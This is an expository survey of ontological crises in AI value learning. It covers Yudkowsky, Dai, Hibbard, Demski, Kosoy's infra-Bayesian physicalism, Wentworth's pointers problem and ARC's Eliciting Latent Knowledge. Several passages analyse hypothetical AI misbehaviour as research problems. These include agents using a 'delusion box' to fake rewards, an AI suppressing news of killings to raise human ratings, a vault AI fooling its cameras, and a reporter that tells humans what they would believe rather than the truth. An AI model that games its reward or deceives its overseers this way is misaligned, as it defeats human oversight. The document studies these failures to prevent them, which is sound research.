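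Free will is more difficult because the old concept may be partly incoherent. People feel that moral responsibility requires free will, yet nobody seems able to define it in a way that fits a world of physical causes, or perhaps any world. Yudkowsky advises mapping the feeling onto a coherent universe as well as possible. One test is to ask what people would think if they had grown up knowing the physics and had never been told it was alarming. They would presumably still hold one another responsible for what they chose to do, and take for granted that choices have causes.

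Some concepts have no physical counterpart, such as caloric, a fluid that scientists once thought explained heat. If a species had built a moral theory on caloric, it could look for the closest real thing to such a fluid, perhaps electricity, and value that. Yudkowsky thinks it would do better to go back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory and attach those to particle motion. He applies the same reasoning to the belief that goodness is whatever God commands. Someone who holds that belief and then stops believing in God can despair, look for the nearest thing to a God to obey, or return to the moral feelings that the theory was meant to explain. All three responses are consistent, but the last probably stretches the person's original outlook least.

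Going back to the feelings behind a value isn't always an improvement. Arbital gives the example of Alice, who believes in private property and then begins to wonder whether anyone can own atoms, since her body constantly exchanges them with the air. She didn't arrive at her belief through a factual mistake, so she can say that people own changing collections of atoms. Throwing out her theory and starting again from her feelings about effort and reward would lose something she cares about for no clear benefit.

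Good conclusions that people reached from false premises are harder to deal with. Belief in souls that God created equal was important to the movement against slavery. An AI that discarded every moral theory with a factual error in its history might discard the idea that all thinking beings have rights, while one that kept every theory it could might keep many cruel ones. Yudkowsky doesn't settle which rule the AI should follow. One suggestion is to let a single person look at the results of each rule and reject any that are horrifying, but an ancient Greek given that power might have rejected a future in which people saw no glory in dying in battle.

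### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Even when X clearly consists of Y, someone has to decide how far Y extends. Imagine a diamond maximizer that learned about carbon before it knew about neutrons. It then discovers that most carbon nuclei have six neutrons and a few have eight. The heavier kind, carbon-14, forms the same chemical bonds. "Six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" both describe nearly all the carbon the agent has ever seen, and its old goal doesn't favour either. (Yudkowsky's definition of diamond allows any number of neutrons, but that is a choice its author made with the physics already in hand.)

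Yudkowsky compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how to value a creature that has only some of them. Chimpanzees have a smaller frontal cortex than humans. They can plan and feel empathy, but they don't use recursive language, in which phrases nest inside other phrases. Two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter.

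A programmer who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions therefore also decides whether chimpanzees are persons, even if unintentionally. A definition that requires recursive language excludes chimpanzees, but it also excludes human infants. One that requires only planning and empathy includes chimpanzees. Misclassifying carbon-14 would make little difference to a diamond maximizer, since only about one in a trillion carbon atoms in living things is carbon-14, but a mistake about who counts as a person could be far worse.

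Yudkowsky suggests that researchers might separate finding the edge cases from deciding them. A formal method could rebind "carbon" to carbon-12, the clear case, and detect that carbon-14 is an edge case to ask about. Deciding the edge cases is much harder to formalise, because the decision could depend on any consideration that people find relevant.

### Ontological crises in humans

The computer engineer Wei Dai is less confident that values can survive such changes. Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's world model contains everyday objects, and its utility function takes lists of those objects as input. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function no longer receives lists of everyday objects, so the robot crashes.

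Dai thinks human values have a similar form. People's everyday models divide the world into the self, other people and matter, and treat all three as basic. In such a model, pain is like a label attached to a person, and being selfish is easy because one object carries the label "self". An AI that modelled only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

Dai argues that humans keep functioning when they learn physics because they never really switch models. They keep the old ontology and the old values, and add rules for consulting physics in particular situations, so they never have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. Dai calls this approach clever but doubts that it will work in a future where people have many copies or merge into group minds. A commenter gives the example of someone who wants everyone's views to have equal weight.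 If one person makes a thousand copies of themselves, it is unclear whether they now have one vote or a thousand and one.

LessWrong's entry on ontological crises uses the loss of religious faith as a clear human example. Dai disagrees, arguing that a world of gods, people and matter is very similar to a world of people and matter with zero gods, and that both are very different from a world of particles. Another commenter takes almost the opposite view, arguing that when a valued thing turns out to be made of parts, we can at least trace it to those parts, which we can't do when it turns out not to exist. Both can be right, because losing belief in a god leaves most of a person's ontology in place, but nothing that remains is an obvious new object for the value they placed on the god.

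Dai also thinks that nihilism deserves fairer consideration. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness and would accept a translation of their values only if it followed from some principle. Evolution put human world models together haphazardly, so there may be no translation principled enough to satisfy these people. One commenter thought the problem was instead underdetermined, with too many acceptable translations. But choosing one of them for no reason would still be arbitrary, so this would do little to satisfy people who object to arbitrariness.

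### Dropping one value at a time

Two days later, Dai (2012), in *Beware Selective Nihilism*, warned against giving up values piecemeal, using physical continuity as an example. Most people would hesitate to enter a teleporter that scans and destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. They would also refuse to let someone gradually alter their body until it housed a very different mind. So they seem to value both physical and psychological continuity.

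In quantum physics, particles have no individual identities, so it makes no sense to ask whether the atoms that leave a teleporter are the ones that went in. Dai read an essay by Yudkowsky as concluding from this that physical continuity isn't worth caring about. But pain and happiness don't appear in fundamental physics either. People agree about ordinary cases of both pain and physical continuity, disagree about exotic ones, and can't define either in terms of particles. Dai recommends keeping every apparent value for now, because people who live without one for long enough might be unable to recover it.

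Yudkowsky replied in the comments that after continuity of particles turned out to be nonsense, he still valued continuity, but of causes or of patterns instead. Dai answered that people may value several kinds of continuity, in which case preserving one doesn't preserve the others.

Tyrrell McAllister, another commenter, made the stronger objection that what matters is whether a concept reduces to physics, not whether it appears there as a basic item. Pain may well reduce to something physical, while some talk of physical continuity does not, so it would be consistent to drop only the latter. Dai accepted the distinction but said Yudkowsky had shown only that continuity can't mean "the same particles", not that it can't mean anything else. Dai seems to be right about this, and the exchange suggests that an agent should check more than one way of giving a value meaning before discarding it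 as meaningless.

It is also uncertain whether people value physical continuity to begin with. One commenter doubted it because the writers of the original *Star Trek* seemed to have no qualms about including teleporters. Carl Shulman replied that teleportation looks like instant travel on screen, and that viewers would react very differently if the machine slowly burned the traveller to ashes and then grew a copy in a vat.

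### A default without an algorithm

To use Yudkowsky's principle, an agent needs a procedure for finding Y. A commenter on Dai's post called atucker proposed one: work out what made you apply the old label, and describe that process in the new ontology. If $\lambda(y)$ is the label that the agent's old recognition process would give to a new state $y$, and $u$ is its old utility function, then

$$U'(y)=u\big(\lambda(y)\big)$$

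This resembles de Blanc's translation, but $\lambda$ comes from studying the agent itself, whereas $\phi$ comes from comparing the behaviour of two models. The comments on *Ontological Crisis in Humans* include a similar argument that the world determines a person's mental map and the map determines the person's judgements, so those judgements were always about the real world. Dai asked what process could produce a map from any possible state of the world. An agent's senses produce a map of the room it is in, but to make plans it also needs labels for situations that no one is there to observe.

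A second commenter restated atucker's proposal as adding an adaptor to the utility function, but withdrew the endorsement in the same comment because "Sometimes the old ontology doesn't make sense." This can happen in two ways. The old ontology may have no label for a new case. For instance, if it treats minds as souls without parts, it has no label for a mind with brain damage. Or it may have two labels for what is now a single case. Suppose the old ontology assigned utility 1 to "travelled by teleporter" and utility 0 to "died and was replaced by a replica". If physics describes both as the same event, $\lambda$ would have to return both labels at once. Averaging the utilities to 0.5 would match neither of the agent's original judgements.

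atucker's reply was that in such cases one has to ask what made the old concept valuable. Part of the value of a person's continuity, for example, is that what you do with them today makes a difference to them later. If you arrange to have lunch with someone, you want the person who turns up to remember it. A teleporter preserves this. atucker had called this approach "probably more dangerous", and it does leave the agent free to decide that the old value wasn't worth keeping.

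Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) objects that descriptions of these crises tend to use examples where it is fairly obvious how humans would want to resolve them. Heat is one such example, so it supports the claim that value can survive a change of ontology but provides little evidence about cases where people don't already know the answer.

### The person example

The principle gives the right result for someone sitting in a chair. The person consists of atoms, so those atoms, arranged as they are, inherit the person's value. The AI avoids the mistake of the agent that gave everyone alive a value of zero because it found no people among the basic objects in its model. It still has to find the right atoms, and the simplest way would be to apply its old recognition process to the new model. But that process may be flawed. If it learned to recognise people by their shape, a statue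 will inherit a person's value too.

The principle helps much less with embryos, irreversible comas and minds in computers. The old utility function gave most of them no value that could be inherited. Asking what people would think if they had always known the facts doesn't help much either, since many people have grown up knowing about cells and brains and still disagree about embryos. The AI can learn from the chimpanzee example that any definition precise enough to apply to atoms will settle these cases, so it should find out which ones a definition settles, and how, before adopting it.

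If there are no souls, there is no Y to inherit their value. De Blanc's agent would carry on baptising people because baptism plays the part in its new model that salvation played in the old one. Yudkowsky would advise going back to whatever made people care about souls, such as concern for how others fare in the long run, and attaching the value to that. A human can do this because they still have that concern. An AI that has stored only the instruction to count saved souls has nothing earlier to return to. It is more like the aliens in another of Arbital's examples, who are born feeling that right means whatever an all-knowing Hive Queen commands. When they learn that she doesn't know everything, they can accept a queen who knows a lot, or try to build one who knows more. If the AI's designers had kept the choices and statements from which it first learned to value souls, it could look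 for the concern behind them.

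## Utilities defined on percepts, events or computations

De Blanc's map, multi-level models and Yudkowsky's default all transfer value from the things in an old model to the things in a new one. An agent would not need this transfer if its utility function referred only to things that every model must cover. Researchers have tried defining utility on the agent's sensor readings, the propositions it can form about the world, and the computations that the world carries out.

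### Rewards for sensor readings

A robot's camera delivers the same pixels whether the robot models the world in terms of people or atoms, so a utility function that takes only pixels as input stays well defined through any change of model. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually works this way, with the reward arriving as one more input.

De Blanc rejected such goals because the agent might manipulate its inputs. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalised this worry with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace what its sensors deliver with anything it likes. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their argument for an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and let $r$ be its average reward without the box if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least $p$, because a working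 box delivers a reward of 1 every time. Ignoring the box is worth at most $rp+(1-p)$. So the agent will use it whenever

$$p>rp+(1-p),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

An agent that earns 0.8 by honest work will switch to the box once $p$ passes about 0.83, and it can bring $p$ as close to 1 as it needs by exploring. Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion about agents whose goals are defined on observations and agents that try to predict their observations. Only agents that seek knowledge for its own sake have no consistent reason to use the box.

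Suppose the AI in the person example gets its reward for camera images of people. Its goal is defined on the images rather than on people, so it has no ontological crisis when it learns that there are only atoms. It will go on valuing the images, and someone sitting in a chair will earn it as much reward as before. But a photograph of a person taped over the lens will earn it the same reward.

### Hibbard's two steps

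People can usually care about things they can't currently see. Hibbard couldn't see or hear his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them to be reasonably happy, using a mental model of them shaped by earlier observations. A film deceives the senses, but viewers use what they see to update their picture of a make-believe world rather than the real one.

Hibbard's proposal gives an artificial agent the same structure. The agent first finds the model that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations:

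$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $q$ ranges over candidate models and the prior $\rho$ favours short ones. The agent then computes utility from the model's internal states, averaging over the sequences of states $z$ that could have produced the history:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P\big(z\mid h,\lambda(h)\big)\,u_{\lambda(h)}(h,z)$$

In one of Hibbard's two examples, a variable in the environment holds its value for four time steps and then is randomly reset to true or false. The agent scores 1 whenever its action matches the variable's next value. By watching, it can predict three steps out of four and must guess the other, for an average of $0.75+0.25\times0.5=0.875$. If it overrode its own sensor, it would lose track of the variable and its average would fall to 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. Hibbard points out that the incentive to do so depends on the environment being unpredictable.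 If the environment were deterministic, an agent that had learned it perfectly would no longer need its sensors. Hibbard also acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof.

An agent whose utility depends on the state of the world can still have an incentive to delude its own sensors. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers states that include any delusion affecting the agent's sensors. The reward the sensor delivers is then a function of the state, and it is highest when a delusion fixes it at 1. To remove the incentive, the utility function has to depend only on the part of the state that delusions don't affect, and someone has to identify that part.

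Hibbard's proposal also needs a binding step, because designers can't name the variables of a model that the agent has yet to learn. They instead write a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and supply photographs, recordings and descriptions of John Smith. An algorithm then looks for a matching structure in the learned model. Hibbard assumes that such algorithms will exist and does not describe one. The specification may match several structures or none. If it matches none, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), adds that errors in the model become errors in the utility function, and that even a good model is only an approximation, so the utility function computed from it is too.

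This does give the AI a record of the goal that doesn't depend on any particular model. When the AI replaces its model, it loses the stored variable called "person present" but keeps its photographs and descriptions of people. After adopting the atomic model, it could search that model for whatever fits them and would have a good chance of finding the person in the chair. Arbital suggested a similar search for diamonds, which has the same trouble with specifications that fit too many things. If the specification described a soul, the search would find either nothing or whatever the matching algorithm happened to accept.

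### Preferences over propositions

Hibbard's agent still needs to find its goal inside a complete model. Abram Demski questions whether utility should depend on complete descriptions of the world at all. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) argues against what Demski calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about which physical configuration of the universe, or "world", is the real one. Its preferences are a function that gives every world a number, and a computer program could calculate that function to any desired accuracy.

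If worlds are lists of facts about quarks and the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, its utility function has to contain detectors for them. The agent would need new detectors every time its model of physics changed.

Demski prefers the framework of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, which does without worlds. It starts from events, which are propositions that the agent can combine with "and", "or" and "not". Every event $A$ that the agent considers possible has both a probability $P(A)$ and a utility $U(A)$. If $A$ splits into two events $B$ and $C$ that can't both happen, then

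$$U(A)=\frac{P(B)\,U(B)+P(C)\,U(C)}{P(B)+P(C)}$$

The utility of an event $A$ is the average utility of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. In the reductive view, an agent would calculate this average from the utilities of worlds. Here the formula is only a consistency condition, and the agent can evaluate $A$ before it has thought of any parts. Under the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms, every event can be described in more detail, so no event describes a world completely. Tables and quarks have the same standing, since the agent infers both from experience.

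Suppose an agent gives the event "Ana is happy" a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 8. It then learns enough about brains to distinguish two cases. Either Ana is happy because her life is going well, with probability 0.4, or she is happy only because of a drug, with probability 0.1. The formula requires

$$0.4\,U(\text{life})+0.1\,U(\text{drug})=4$$

and many pairs of utilities satisfy it. The last column shows what happens to the utility of "Ana is happy" if the drug becomes common, so that the probabilities change to 0.2 and 0.3.

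| Happy because life is going well | Happy because of the drug | "Ana is happy" today | "Ana is happy" once the drug is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 12 | 8 | 10 |

The agent can go on valuing Ana's happiness without having to express it in terms of neurons. But the axioms accept all three rows, and an agent with the utilities in the last row would want to give Ana the drug. When a better model adds finer distinctions, the old values fix only a certain average of the new ones.

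### Utilities that no program can compute

Demski's other argument concerns computability. In one example, pressing a button on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. Each possible world can be written as an endless string of 0s and 1s, with a 1 on the day of the press. A program can read the string until it finds a 1 and then output 10. If the string is all zeros, the program will read forever, because a 1 could still follow any finite number of zeros. This utility function is simple to state, but no program computes it, so reductive utility excludes it.

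An agent that works with events needs only a probability of ever pressing the button, which it can update daily. For example, it might assign probability 1/4 to pressing on the first day, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. Its expected utility starts at 0, then falls to about −3.3 after one day without a press and to −6 after two. Pressing immediately is worth 10, so the agent does that.

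Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, is unconvinced. Kosoy's review of Demski's essay replaces the convenient probabilities with a rule under which someone picks a computer program at random and the button is pressed on day $n$ if the program halts after $n$ steps. Anyone can simulate this process, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts. This is Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can compute. Switching from worlds to events therefore makes only some uncomputable utility functions manageable. Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs such functions.

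Kosoy agrees with Demski that ontology poses a real problem but thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker framework offers only a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their desirability, and would prove that an agent built this way behaves well. Demski's hope is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It lets an agent revise its expectations in any way that a clever bettor could not easily exploit. But Demski concedes that where delay brings some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while always believing it would eventually press it.

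Demski later wrote, apparently to another reader, that the essay had combined computability with the other assumptions to make several points at once, and had set up "a false dichotomy for illustration". Someone could reject worlds and keep computable utilities, or the reverse. Kosoy's question about the language remains open.

In the person example, this framework lets the AI keep the proposition "there is a person in the chair" when it learns about atoms, and add propositions about atoms alongside it. To plan in terms of atoms, it then needs the probability that a given arrangement of them is a person, so its conditional probabilities now bind the concept of a person to atoms. For someone in a chair, the AI can estimate these probabilities from experience, though it may count statues as people if everything person-shaped in its experience also had a mind. For an embryo, it might settle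 on a probability of 0.4. But if everyone agrees on the biology and disagrees only about whether the word "person" applies, no observation could change that number, and it would be a moral judgement expressed as a probability.

As in the diamond example, the AI will keep acting to save souls as long as it assigns even a tiny probability to souls being saved. If that probability reaches exactly zero, the formula divides zero by zero and the event's utility is undefined.

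### Valuing what the universe computes

Kosoy's own answer to the ontology problem keeps utility functions but changes what they apply to. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) first consider giving every physical theory a map to one fixed ontology in which the agent's values make sense, which resembles translation by a map between models. They reject this approach because it makes some absurd theories too short to describe. Once a theory includes a rule for picking out paperclips, it takes only a few more bits to add that a constant of physics doubles when all the paperclips are red. An agent that favours short theories would assign that possibility far too much probability.

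Another proposal assigns value to computations. In this view, a brain matters because of the program it runs, and the same program would matter as much on a computer. Physical theories change, but the set of possible programs does not, so a utility function over programs never needs a new domain.

The agent then uses the bridge transform to work out which programs a given physical universe runs. Suppose a table gives an output for every program. The agent can't run every program itself, so it doesn't know which of many possible tables is correct, but it has beliefs that link tables to physical events, such as "if this program outputs 1, the lamp will light". For each physical history, the bridge transform considers sets of tables that are indistinguishable given that history. If all the tables in such a set agree about a program's output, the universe has run that program.

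Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses the example of 7 × 9. If some tables in the set give 63 and others give 42, then nothing in the history can depend on the answer, so nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

The lamp can also depend only partly on the program's output. Suppose it lights with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for an agent with no idea which output is correct, the probability that the program did not run is at most 1 minus the distance between the two distributions, which is $1-(0.9-0.2)=0.3$ in this case. If the lamp behaved identically for both outputs, the bound would be 1, and the program might not have run at all.

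None of this works with ordinary probabilities, because an agent that was already certain of the answer to 2 + 2 would have only one table left and would conclude that the universe was computing 2 + 2 whatever happened in it. Kosoy and Appel therefore use infra-Bayesianism, which represents beliefs as a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst case. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) explains that researchers developed it for agents that cannot include the true environment among their hypotheses. This is always true of an agent that is part of the universe.

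The most useful theorem for an agent whose model changes is that refining the model may reveal further computations but never overturns a conclusion that some computation was running. This holds, for example, when the agent replaces a model of everyday objects with a compatible model of atoms, even if the new model has no variable called "person".

Someone still has to specify which programs matter. To make an agent value diamonds, Kosoy and Appel would take a theory in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, such as classical physics, and write it as a program that computes how a state of affairs develops. A history containing diamonds counts as real if the universe runs that program on it. Whether diamonds exist in an unfamiliar universe could depend on the theory chosen, and Kosoy and Appel regard that choice as a matter of definition. They don't yet know how to handle theories that involve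 chance. Human values would require a "theory of people", which they suppose is implicit in our brains. Such a theory would be rough and incomplete, and a commenter asked what evidence there was that their method could turn rough theories into usable goals.

### Why more can never be worse

The original bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal that it is. Combined with planning for the worst case, this leads to the monotonicity principle, under which an agent must never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. The destruction of everything is then the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse, no matter how its inhabitants fare.

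Kosoy illustrates the principle with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Suppose the agent's designers try to make the green room bad. They give the red room a utility of 1 and the green room, where the agent suffers, a utility of −5. The agent can't rule out further computations, so it values each situation at the lowest utility of any situation in which at least the same experiences occur.

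| Experiences that occur | Utility the designers wrote | Utility the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −5 |
| Red room only | 1 | −4 |
| Green room only | −5 | −5 |
| Both | −4 | −4 |

The green room makes no difference in the last column. The agent would do nothing to prevent the suffering, because as far as it can tell, the suffering might be happening anyway.

In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023), David Matolcsi objects that the monotonicity principle contradicts the intuition that creating people who suffer is bad. Matolcsi also argues that the problem isn't specific to valuing computations, because the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism in general under a few reasonable extra assumptions, and that this counts against applying the framework at all.

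Kosoy and Appel saw the problem from the start. They thought the most plausible explanation was that humans are not perfect physicalists, but allowed that the formalism might be wrong. They argued that an AI limited in this way might still do little harm in practice. It would choose badly between destroying everything and something worse, but it would face that choice only after much had already gone wrong. A more likely danger is that an AI tries to satisfy several people by giving each a separate world, and counts Alice's world as a success even though it contains what Bob considers atrocities. A year later Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every known solution required accepting something philosophically strange.

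Ogren's 2025 article removes the principle, using mathematics that Ogren credits to Kosoy. Its "conservative" bridge transform keeps only the possibilities in which the universe runs as little as the agent's beliefs allow, plus whatever is needed to keep those beliefs consistent. The agent can now conclude that a program is not running, so it can prefer a world without the green room.

The conservative transform can cause a problem when the agent's ontology changes. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021 and warned that it would not be compatible with refinement. Suppose the agent's model describes a laptop as a closed grey box. The original transform leaves open whether a mind is running inside, while the conservative one implies that no mind is. With a finer model that includes the laptop's chips, the agent may later discover that there is one. It can then correct its belief,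 but it may already have thrown the laptop away.

The theory also has few results on learning so far. Ogren calls this its biggest hole, since nobody has proved regret bounds for physicalist agents (limits on how much they lose while still learning about the world). *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) extends the framework to quantum physics but describes it as "still somewhat tentative". LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index lists sixteen posts from 2025. Only Ogren's has physicalism in its title, and most of the others concern learning theory and decision theory. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding proposal for a team of two, lists its main areas as compositional learning, agents that reason about their own thinking, and interactions among several agents. Physicalism appears there only as part of a candidate alignment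 method called Physicalist Superimitation.

### Which program is a person?

An AI that valued the right computations would handle some cases in the person example better than any method based on appearance or behaviour. It could distinguish someone sitting in a chair from a statue, because only the person's atoms carry out a person's thinking. A human mind running on a computer would count in full. So would one that the AI simulated while planning, so the AI would have to be careful about how closely it imagined anyone's suffering. Whether a patient in an irreversible coma counted would depend on how much of the usual computation the chosen theory of people required.

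All of this assumes a rich theory of people, which the AI in the person example doesn't have. In its old model, each person is a piece that is either present or absent. As a program, that theory amounts to little more than a rule that a piece stays where it is until something removes it. A turnstile that counts visitors runs the same program. If the AI's designers converted its old goal into a goal about computations, a building full of turnstiles could satisfy it just as well as a building full of people. The theory of souls is even simpler. Baptism changes one entry from "unsaved" to "saved" and nothing changes it back, so a parish register could implement it.

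## Finding human concepts inside a more capable model

The AI in the person example had a very simple model of people. The people who trained it have a much richer model, and they stated their values in terms of it. If the AI could find human concepts inside its own model, it would matter less how crudely it had first represented them.

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) calls this search the main conceptual barrier to alignment. Wentworth represents a human as an agent that maximises expected utility using a causal model of the world. Nearly everything the human cares about in that model is a latent variable $X$. The human can only act on an estimate, but what they care about is the true value:

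$$\text{they act on } E[u(X)\mid\text{what they have seen}],\qquad\text{they care about } u(X)$$

People can care about facts they may never learn. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out whether that is true.

People also care about things they never think about. Wentworth compares a human world model to a computer program that evaluates only the parts it needs. The model covers billions of strangers, but the person works out details about one of them only when a decision requires it. So even if a person plans perfectly, we can't tell from their choices how much they value the happiness of someone those choices never affect.

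### Keeping atrocities out of the news

Suppose an AI tries to learn people's values by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a mass killing is happening in a remote country, but the pictures rarely reveal it unless they include a news broadcast. People rank a world low when they notice the killing, so the AI may conclude that they want killings kept out of the news.

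Suppose people give a world 10 if it looks free of killings and 0 if they see a killing, and suppose press coverage makes the killing visible in half of the sets of pictures.

| Action | Average rating from pictures | Rating if people knew everything |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Suppress the news reports, at a cost of 1 | 9 | −1 |
| Prevent the killing, at a cost of 2 | 8 | 8 |

An AI that maximises the ratings suppresses the reports. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures would remove this incentive, but people can't foresee everything an action will do, and their models of the world may not be able to represent it. A premodern thinker, for example, would not have had the concepts to judge a plan for genetic engineering.

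The AI therefore has to find what people's latent variables refer to. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as the question of which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. Some latent variables, such as trees, clearly correspond to something. The pattern recurs all over the Earth, and an observer can learn about other trees by examining one, so even an alien with a very different model could discover them. Other latent variables, such as the happiness of ghosts, probably correspond to nothing.

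If the AI plans with the human's model, it will predict badly wherever that model is wrong, but if it plans with its own, that model may not contain the variables that the human's utility function takes as inputs.

Kosoy, reviewing Wentworth's essay, noted how close this is to de Blanc's problem, except that the translation now runs from a person to an AI and not from an agent's old model to its new one. What Kosoy found missing was that people learn. Nobody has a single fixed world model, so a person's values must already apply, in some form, to many hypotheses about the world. Kosoy suggests starting from a loose model that leaves most of its dynamics open and has a reward $R$ for each of its states. Every detailed hypothesis $h$ then comes with its own map $\iota_h$ from detailed states to loose ones, and the value of a detailed state $s$ is

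$$R_h(s)=R\big(\iota_h(s)\big)$$

De Blanc's translation has the same form, but his agent has to search for the map after the crisis, whereas here the map is part of the hypothesis. For example, a person who becomes convinced of atomic theory moves to a hypothesis that already includes a rule for recognising people among atoms.

To help such a person, the AI would need their prior as well as their utility function. Kosoy says it could still do better than the person because it would have different inputs and outputs, including access to a computer it can program. The proposal doesn't specify what the agent should do when two hypotheses predict the same observations but interpret them differently. The loose model also never changes, so if it includes souls, even a purely physical hypothesis has to come with some rule for finding them.

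### Depression and ghosts

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Demski reads Wentworth as mainly describing a mismatch between a person's ontology and an AI's. Even an AI that had extracted the person's values exactly would have them in the person's terms, not its own. Demski separates this from several related problems, such as whether behaviour determines values, and whether an AI that is still unsure of people's values would manipulate people into adopting ones that are easier to satisfy.

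Demski's example is depression. People talk about it as a hidden condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. In the example, humans can only think of depression as a hidden condition, and they want an AI to get rid of it. The AI models every link between the symptoms but has no variable for depression. It could do harm by aiming to convince the humans that depression was gone, and it would do a poor job if it replaced its better model with theirs.

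Wentworth suggests translating between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognise this and not settle for the least bad one. Demski's proposed test is whether people believe that the AI's estimate of depression is correlated with the truth, as they understand it. The test doesn't ask for correlation with people's own estimates, because an AI could achieve that by fooling them. People can sensibly believe that someone else tracks a thing better than they do. They might trust a psychiatrist with a doctorate in research psychology and a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression, even if they couldn't follow the theory. The AI should then pursue people's values using the models that they believe track what they care about. This seems a better standard than agreement with human judgements, but it depends on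 people knowing when to trust an AI, and a persuasive AI could pass the test without deserving to.

An AI that learns there are no ghosts can apparently stop worrying about their happiness, but the case is harder when people have based other values on the ghosts. Demski imagines a society where people try to please the ghosts of their ancestors and justify honesty, diligence and loyalty to family as ways of doing so. On learning that there are no ghosts, they might keep the virtues and drop the explanation. They might drop everything they had justified by the ghosts and keep only such things as pleasure and beauty. Or they might go through their values one by one, asking which they would have held anyway. An AI could perhaps predict which of these they would do, but they might not trust their own first reaction and might want help thinking it through before anyone acted on it.

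One commenter doubted that this would matter much in practice, because few of a person's values depend on ghosts and the rest would still guide them. Another pointed out that people who burn incense for ghosts may also do it out of custom or because they enjoy the smell, and an AI could still serve those motives.

The comments also point out that someone teaching an AI a concept by judging its answers can't tell from those answers whether the AI has learned the intended concept or has learned to predict the judgments.

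### A guarded diamond and two reporters

The Alignment Research Center focused its work on this ambiguity in 2021. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A trained network, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict the footage that will follow. People rate how good the predicted footage looks, and the AI carries out the sequence whose predicted footage they rate highest.

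Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the footage would look perfect. Yet the predictor must represent the trick somehow, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting it to report such facts. (Extra cameras would help for a time, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on an arms race against the AI that runs the vault.)

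The obvious method is to add a second output, called a reporter, to the network. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it will also answer honestly when they aren't sure.

To analyse what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayesian network. The human's network might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for every position in space, recording what is there. One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond's position in the predictor's network and selects the matching value in the human's network. Another, the human simulator, runs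 only the actions and the footage, including the predicted footage, through a copy of the human's network and reports what a human would conclude.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect image in front of the camera | No | Yes |

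People can label only cases like those in the top two rows, where the reporters agree, so training doesn't favor the translator. If people mislabel a few cases, the simulator fits the data better because it copies their mistakes. It doesn't help if the AI understands English perfectly. The AI may know exactly what people mean by "in the vault", and that knowledge helps it predict what they will believe.

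Better data extend the range of tricks a reporter can catch, but only to those a human could think of. One way to get such data is to have a person operate the vault while trying to fool an observer. The operator can label the tricks correctly because they planned them. Suppose a human might think of 100 software vulnerabilities, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that copies the observer gets the answer wrong. A reporter that checks all 100 gets it right, but it still reasons entirely within the human's network, so it will miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

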